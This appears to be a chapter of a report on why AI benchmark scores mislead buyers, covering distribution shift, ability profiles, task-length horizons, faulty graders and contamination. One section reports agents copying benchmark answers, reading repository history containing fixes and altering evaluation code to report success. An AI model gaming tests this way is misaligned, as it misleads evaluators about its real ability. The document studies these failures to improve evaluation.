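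A positive correlation between models' original and shifted accuracy across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in most of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets for subsets on which models with better original test scores did worse. On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 in a subset with 77% of the images. In a dataset of online comments, they found a subset with a negative correlation that contained about half the comments. In PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest such subset contained only 6% of the pictures.

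These results are compatible because a large gain on a few cases can outweigh small losses on many. If a new agent's success rate is 2 points lower on three quarters of the requests and 30 points higher on the rest, its overall success rate is 6 points higher.

Anyone who searches long enough could find a subset with the desired pattern, so the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and checked them with another. Random subsets kept the upward line, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone didn't explain the pattern. The search needs many models and the correct answers for the shifted data. It can explain a failure afterwards, but a retailer couldn't use it before launch to find out which customers the better agent will serve worse.

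Some methods try to forecast a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers, for instance from the model's confidence or from how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on subgroups with strong spurious correlations. They did much better on subgroups without them, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between forecast and actual performance. A retailer could use such a method to monitor a changing mix of requests, but it would be least dependable in cases like the chest tube.

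### Equal scores and different behaviour

The line describes models with a wide range of scores, but buyers often have to choose between models whose scores are almost the same. The line gives little guidance for that choice.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image model 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting values. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For each type of image corruption examined, the correlation between a model's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones was too weak to distinguish from zero.

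D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well in the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. Underspecification differs from a plain mismatch between test and use. Pixelated images reduced the 50 models' performance by different amounts because each model had learned its own way of solving the original task, and the ordinary test didn't reveal these differences. If the only problem had been that the test lacked pixelated images, performance should have dropped about equally for all 50.

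The effect varied considerably. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only twice as large as on comparable ordinary images. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two of the models produced almost equally accurate probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy clearly differed for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the difference.

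For the retailer, this is another reason a good record doesn't carry over to a new version of the agent. A score of 90% for the retrained model, too, doesn't show that it will treat unusual customers the way the old one did. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each required behaviour, such as changing only the customer's name and checking whether the agent's decision stays the same.

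One stress test doesn't replace the others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study that tested more than 500 image models on five measures, including accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of unfamiliar data and calibration. Almost every change to the training process improved only one measure, though starting from a pretrained model improved several. CSET concludes that real-world performance may also fail to improve when other measures do.

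### From image models to agents

These studies mostly concern classifiers that assign one of a few labels to an image, so they are more useful for forming hypotheses about today's agents than for forecasting their reliability. The text models in Salaudeen and Zhang's study ranged from BERT to GPT-2, both far weaker than the models in current agents. It is also less clear what counts as original data for a model that has learned from much of the internet. In a small-scale example from Miller and colleagues, models that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test than the usual linear trend would predict.

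In the 2026 reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% on airline tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 80%. Multiplying each score by the agent's robustness to paraphrase gives an estimated score of about 69% for Gemini and 80% for GPT-5.5 when a hurried customer writes the request. GPT-5.5 therefore moves from 2 points behind Gemini to 11 points ahead. The older models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, remain behind both, at about 52% and 57%. This fits the pattern from image recognition, where large differences in score hold up better than small ones when the data change. But four agents and 26 tasks are too few to establish a linear relationship between the original and adjusted scores, and paraphrasing is a much milder change than moving from a benchmark to real customers.

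Language models with nearly equal benchmark scores can also behave differently, as the warm-sounding models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did. That difference came from a deliberate change in training, not a random seed, so the case shows that ordinary benchmarks can miss such differences but doesn't show how often they arise by chance.

### The Epic sepsis model

For years, hospitals have used a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and it has worked differently from place to place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

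Independent evaluations then gave very mixed results. The usual measure is discrimination, here the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than one who doesn't. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that it ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across evaluations of the original model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list possible reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. This is the same problem as with the chest tubes. The developers had also compared the model's predictions with outcome labels that weren't clinical, so what counted as correct in the test differed from what mattered to doctors.

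Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the model was trained using an international clinical definition of sepsis. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave values between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. At each site, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

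| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Probability of ranking patients correctly | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Risk score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Three of the four sites matched or exceeded Epic's figures, so the figures weren't too optimistic this time. The new version also outperformed the original, which had scored between 0.65 and 0.84, at every site. But Epic's narrow range didn't show how much the results would vary, or that the right alert threshold at one hospital could be more than twice that at another.

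Reweighting would have failed here too. Suppose MetroHealth had taken Michigan's results and corrected them for its own, lower rate of sepsis. The expected share of correct alerts would have been

(0.60 × 0.018)/(0.60 × 0.018 + 0.17 × 0.982) = 6%.

The measured share was 20%. The correction assumes that patients without sepsis trigger false alarms equally often everywhere, but at MetroHealth they did so about a quarter as often as in Michigan. Shorter visits are one likely reason. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient received 93 scores in Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth, so each visit there had fewer chances for a false alarm. The hospitals had also tuned the model separately. Here, the correction's error would have made the model look worse than it was.

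The results also depend on how the scores are judged and which patients are included. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, it did for only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold. In Michigan, staff would have had to evaluate 69 of those scores to find one true case. The table leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

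Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients and to suppress repeated alerts. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

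## Predicting success from the features of a task

Reweighting a score for a new mix of requests works best when the request types are narrow, but then each type has few test tasks. Evaluators can instead rate every task on a few features, such as how much reasoning it takes, and use all the tasks to estimate how success depends on those ratings. The retailer could then forecast how its agent will handle a complaint about five orders even if no test task involved more than two.

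### Item response theory

Educational testers have long modelled exam results in a similar way. Item response theory gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each question, or item, a difficulty *b* on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* sets how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Suppose the agent's ability is 2, *a* is 1.5, and a question about one order has a difficulty of 0.5. The agent's chance of success is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−2.25)), or 90%.

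Testers estimate abilities and difficulties together from the results of many test takers on the same questions, much as NIST's model did for language models. This makes the standard version unsuitable for forecasting, because a request that arrives tomorrow has no past results from which to estimate its difficulty. A variant called the linear logistic test model calculates difficulty from a question's features:

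*b* = starting value + sum over features of (weight × amount of the feature).

If each additional order in a complaint adds 0.7 to the difficulty, the agent has a 77% chance of success with two orders and a 12% chance with five. The forecast for five orders assumes that the fifth adds as much difficulty as the second, but tests on complaints with only one or two orders can't show whether this is true.

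### Scoring what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; revised version published under the same title in *Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues score each task on 18 demands general enough to apply to almost any written task. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what another person believes. Five are fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the task is and how much time it takes. They add a nineteenth number, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

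The demand levels run from 0 to 5, and level 5 also covers anything harder. A task's level is the lowest *l* for which at least 95% of samples of 10^*l* people would include someone who could solve it. Zhou and colleagues define it as the highest such *l*, but they must mean the lowest, because larger samples are more likely to include a solver. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure limit, between about 0.3% and 3% of people could solve a level-3 task. Zhou and colleagues use this definition as a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration of the scales to future work.

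GPT-4o, a language model, assigned levels to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written rubrics with three examples for each level. To check its work, five of the paper's authors scored a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final scores averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 are usually considered good. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics as their designers intended, but people outside the project might interpret them differently.

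The demand levels also show that benchmarks with similar labels can test very different things, which a buyer could not anticipate from the labels alone. Zhou and colleagues compare four benchmarks that their creators describe as tests of reasoning. One model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on the easiest and 13.3% on the hardest. It scored slightly lower on GPQA than on an easier set of olympiad problems because GPQA, though it demands less reasoning, also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

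### Building an ability profile

To measure a system's ability on one demand, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that demand. They leave out questions with a higher level on any other demand, so that a failure on a chemistry question, for example, is less likely to be due to the logical reasoning it requires. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rate at each level. The system's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%, and its 18 abilities form its ability profile.

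Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions in that group correctly. If the group contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. This makes ability useful when the mix of tasks changes, but a buyer cannot rely on the system for tasks at its ability level, because it would fail half of them.

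The curve is also uncertain for strong models. The battery has few questions at level 5, and the best models still answer many of them correctly. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

### Accuracy on familiar and new tasks

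To forecast success on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor, called an assessor, for each language model. The assessor takes a question's 19 numbers and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Zhou and colleagues compare it with a random forest that uses a numerical summary of the question's wording, and with a small language model trained to predict success from the full text.

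The table shows averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Discrimination is again 0.5 for forecasts no better than chance, and calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates.

| Questions used to test the assessor | Discrimination: demands | Discrimination: wording summary | Discrimination: language model | Calibration error: demands | Calibration error: language model |
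| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demands ranked questions no better than the trained language model did, but their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage was clearer on new benchmarks, where predictions based on the wording summary were slightly worse than chance. The wording probably contains more spurious correlations, while a need for difficult logic is likely to affect success on any benchmark.

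Discrimination on new benchmarks was worse for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the general decline partly to gaps in the training questions and partly to a shortage of very hard ones. They expect broader coverage to make predictions as accurate as on familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this. The shortage of hard questions is a bigger problem for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

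Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The paper's main results give discrimination and calibration instead of accuracy. The closest figure is GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.83 on new benchmarks. An accuracy figure would also need a baseline, because an assessor that always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

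A later paper, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to select smaller sets of test questions so that evaluation takes fewer resources. This is a different use from forecasting success in a new setting.

### The share of cases a buyer can trust

The retailer could use an assessor to decide which requests the agent handles and which go to staff. The agent would get only requests whose predicted chance of success is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the failure rate among the requests the agent handles, but leaves more work for staff.

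Suppose the assessor sorts requests into three groups, containing 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. The agent solves 99% of the requests in the first group, 88% in the second and 42% in the third. Its overall success rate is still 90%.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Share the agent can handle | Requests a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 50,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 45,000 |
| 1% | 60% | 30,000 |
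| 0.5% | none | 0 |

*PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark for this use of assessors. It scores each pair of a language model and an assessor by the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors below 5%, 10% or 20%. Scoring the assessor alone would favour a model that always fails, since its failures are perfectly predictable. The assessor can't use the model's answer, so the retailer could redirect a request before the agent acted on it.

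Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairings of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which predict from a question's wording whether a model will answer it correctly. Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than chance at telling successes from failures, and the best had a discrimination of around 0.7. With an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairings could accept a good share of questions, partly because the strongest model answered 75% of them correctly. The share dropped sharply at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pairing. Results were weaker still when the researchers trained the assessors on one benchmark and tested them on another.

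The best pairing also depended on the tolerance. One pairing could accept more questions than another at 20% but fewer at 10%, so the retailer would have to set its tolerance before choosing a system. In the pairing that did best at 20%, some of the assessor's most confident mistakes were on short questions that looked straightforward. A request that looks easy to the shop's staff may therefore be unsuitable for the system to handle unsupervised.

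These assessors were baselines, and demand levels or a model's internal activations might predict errors better. PredictaBoard also sets each threshold using the test results themselves. The retailer would have to set its threshold from earlier requests instead, and the failure rate among later requests could be higher than planned.

### Task length as the only feature

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, forecasts success from one feature of a task, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon as the length at which that chance is 80%. Both lengths refer to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

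Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates them. METR runs each model about eight times per task, measures how long people take, and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve is

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. This is the formula from item response theory with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and a doubling of the longest horizon about every seven months since 2019.

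An alternative model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, as if errors compounded over equal steps. Success then halves with each additional *h* minutes:

*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Setting this to 0.8 gives *t*/*h* = log₂(1.25), or about 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model.

Claude Opus 4.5's published horizons on METR's original tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. With the same 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The model's success rate therefore fell much more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. Because the two curves meet at the 50% horizon, the model's success rate was higher than the constant rate implies on tasks longer than that, and lower on shorter ones.

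| Required success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task on a logistic curve through both horizons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

Splitting a five-hour project into half-hour tasks isn't enough to get dependable work from this model, because it would still fail about one in five of them. On tasks of nearly ten hours, though, the flatter curve gives a success rate of 40% instead of 25%. That could be valuable if someone can easily check the results and discard the failures.

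The last row of the table is an extrapolation, and other curves give very different values. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the failure rate change during a task. The exponent in the constant-rate formula becomes −(*t*/*h*)^*k*, where a *k* of 1 would mean a constant rate. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. His curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord, who had earlier proposed the constant rate, concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

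At *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 15% of the 50% horizon, so even Hamilton's typical curve is steeper than Opus 4.5's published figures imply. Ord finds this puzzling because Hamilton's estimates of *k* were similar for Opus 4.5 and other agents. He suggests the data for any single model may be too noisy to explain the difference.

A flat curve also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because the tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but is 0.1% a minute on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half. Its 50% horizon would be 112 minutes and its 80% horizon 24 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Most of its failures on short tasks would come from the difficult half. If the retailer could recognise the difficult tasks by some feature other than length, it could give the agent much longer easy tasks, which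 a forecast from length alone would rule out.

### Horizons outside tidy software tasks

Kwa and colleagues make their forecast about automating month-long software projects conditional on their results carrying over to real work. To examine this, they rated their longer tasks for messiness, using features such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than would be expected from how long the tasks take humans, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. These results support the trend more than they support any particular time horizon, since a buyer with messy work would have to expect a shorter horizon.

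The original tasks all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, using data that were often less detailed and less robust. Horizons varied widely between domains and were far shorter for computer use than for software tasks. The retailer can therefore infer little about a five-minute refund request from a horizon of several hours in programming. A task also counts as completed when the grader accepts it, and METR's study of software maintainers, described in the next section, examines how much that criterion leaves out.

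By 2026, too few tasks were long enough to measure the best models reliably. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Estimating the task length at which success falls to 50% requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

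### From test questions to customer requests

To use any of these predictors, the retailer has to know a request's features before the agent starts. The text of the request may not show much of what makes it difficult. For example, a customer writes "Where is my refund?", and the agent discovers five orders, two partial refunds and a closed bank account only after opening the account. An assessor that scored only the message would rate the request as easy. The retailer could add the number of orders and the payment history from its own database, but it would need past results to learn how those features affect success. Task length is similarly hard to use, because nobody knows how long a new kind of request takes until someone has handled a few.

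The demand rubrics could also be less dependable on such requests than on benchmark questions. Zhou and colleagues used only questions with one objectively correct answer and left out tasks that need long answers. The human scorers disagreed on some questions because they lacked specialist knowledge or came from different cultures. A smaller language model agreed less closely with the human consensus (0.74) than GPT-4o did, and its scores led to less accurate forecasts. Before relying on the levels, the retailer could have experienced staff score a few hundred real requests and compare their scores with the model's.

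Even correct demand levels wouldn't show the effect of the longer refund period at Christmas, because the longer period barely changes a request's demands. They also wouldn't show the leak that occurs when two customers have the same name, because none of the 18 scales measures it. The scales predict whether a system can give a correct answer. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's authors, suggests extending them to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. That would be closer to the retailer's concern about severe violations.

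The remaining error also limits how the retailer can use the forecasts. An average calibration error of 4 percentage points, as on new benchmarks, would be tolerable for planning how many staff to hire but far too large for identifying requests with a failure rate below 1%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictors on benchmark questions they had held back, as did Pacchiardi and colleagues. Their results show how well forecasts carry over from one benchmark to another, which is a weaker test than comparing forecasts with a company's records. The retailer could make that comparison on a small scale by reviewing 300 live requests with a predicted success rate of 97%. It should find about nine failures, and anything from 3 to 15 would be consistent with the forecast. Thirty failures would mean the agent was failing more than three times as often as predicted, even if the assessor had been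 accurate on every benchmark.

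## When passing the test is not the same as doing the job

Even if the test tasks match the customers' requests exactly, a pass shows only that the grader accepted the result. The grader for the kettle task checks only for a wrongful refund, so it passes both an agent that explains the 30-day limit and one that never answers the customer. Construct validity is how well a score measures what its users think it measures, in this case good customer service. Most of the evidence on how scores lose construct validity comes from programming benchmarks, because experienced developers can review work that an automatic grader has passed.

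### Graders that check too little

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the agent a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix. The agent passes if its change satisfies a hidden set of tests. Some tests fail on the old code and succeed once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works. None checks whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. When a grader leaves out part of the job like this, the score overstates how well the agent does the whole job.

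In March 2026, METR published a study of how much too high the benchmark scores were. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, and didn't tell them which changes a model had written. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

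Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below it before the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the changes passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

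The adjustment assumes that the maintainers' strictness affected human and AI work equally. It also depends on only 47 changes, so the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points. The average gap would be large at either end of that range, about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with 81%.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, such as bad style or disregard for the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere, and some didn't solve the reported problem even though they passed every test. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also rejected more of its passing changes because they didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many test failures became passes that the maintainers rejected only for code quality, and Claude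 Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

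METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and revise the change. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The study measures first drafts, and a company whose developers send work back for revision could use more of those drafts. The revisions would take time, which trials of developer productivity are designed to measure.

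### Wrong answer keys

A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and reports $708. The answer key requires $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights, so the agent fails.

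OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One set of tests, for example, imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

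The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still well above an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark. If nobody could solve those problems without inside knowledge, the highest score anyone could honestly get would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that and 100% didn't measure ability.

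OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. By July 2026 it had audited that one too and withdrawn the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the unflagged tasks, so neither could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

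Three of the four common flaws make scores too low: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, makes scores too high. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about this fourth flaw. The engineers named it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%.

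The top pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some because the tests were weak, and others because it guessed correctly or knew the original fix.

### Errors in τ-bench

The airline tasks in τ-bench had a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy and calibration were both better on the clean tasks. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key wrongly marks its solution as a failure. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably.

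Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same benchmark separately in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found errors in 25 tasks. The expected actions contradicted the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading had errors in the other eight. Removing these tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so nearly half the benchmark recorded failures almost regardless of which agent was tested.

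Wrong keys lower some agents' scores more than others. Some of the nine keys that contradicted the policy required a cancellation the policy didn't allow. An agent that followed the policy would fail such a task, while one that gave in to the customer could pass. If the retailer's tests contained keys like this, they would favour the agent most likely to pay out wrong refunds.

The search for errors was also one-sided. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and skipped runs that the grader had marked as successes. OpenAI's first audit also started from failures. Both could find good work that the grader rejected, but neither was designed to find bad work that it accepted. METR mostly checked work that the grader had accepted, which helps explain why its study found inflated scores while the audits found mostly deflated ones. A buyer who wants to know the net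 effect has to review samples of both passes and failures.

Benchmark authors can fix many of these errors before anyone runs the test. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected retail and airline tasks. Scores from before and after such corrections aren't comparable, even if the benchmark keeps its name.

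### Answers the model has already seen

Even when the grader is correct, a score will be too high if the model learned the answers in training. Researchers call this contamination. SWE-bench is particularly vulnerable to it because the projects, their bug reports and the fixes are all public.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem when given a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the code changed by a fix and the comment above it, and Gemini 3 Flash described details of a fix when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that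 it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers. They don't show how many points this added to a score, because a model that can recite a fix might have worked it out without having seen it. However, OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that copied answers from benchmark datasets on public websites, looked up solutions to security challenges in blogs, and changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. On SWE-bench, some agents read the project's version history, which contained the later fix. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models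 this way. Epoch AI now removes the later history and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Counting copied answers can overstate how much copying inflates a score. According to an industry article by Hyrax (2026), an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, tasks with retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those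 tasks without help.

Looking up a known fix is often sensible in real work, but a company usually wants an agent to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The retailer has some protection if it writes its own tasks and keeps them private, unless the agent can open the folder that holds the answer key.

### A different harness or provider

A buyer may use the same model that was tested, but often with different software around it, known as a harness. A developer that tunes its harness for a benchmark will report a higher score than a buyer with a basic harness can match, while an evaluator with a basic harness will underestimate what a well-designed product can do.

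Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. When Epoch AI upgraded its own harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. If a developer made a similar upgrade between publishing two scores, the increase could be mistaken for progress in the model.

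The company that hosts a model also affects its results, particularly for open models, which many companies can run. Epoch AI tested the same models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and found that every model's results varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when traffic was too high. Providers generally served newer models worse than established ones. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's charts, GLM-4.6, a newer model, scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

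In this experiment, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public leaderboard, Epoch normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. The leaderboard's approach is better for comparing models, but the experiment's is closer to what customers experience, since an answer that never arrives doesn't help them.

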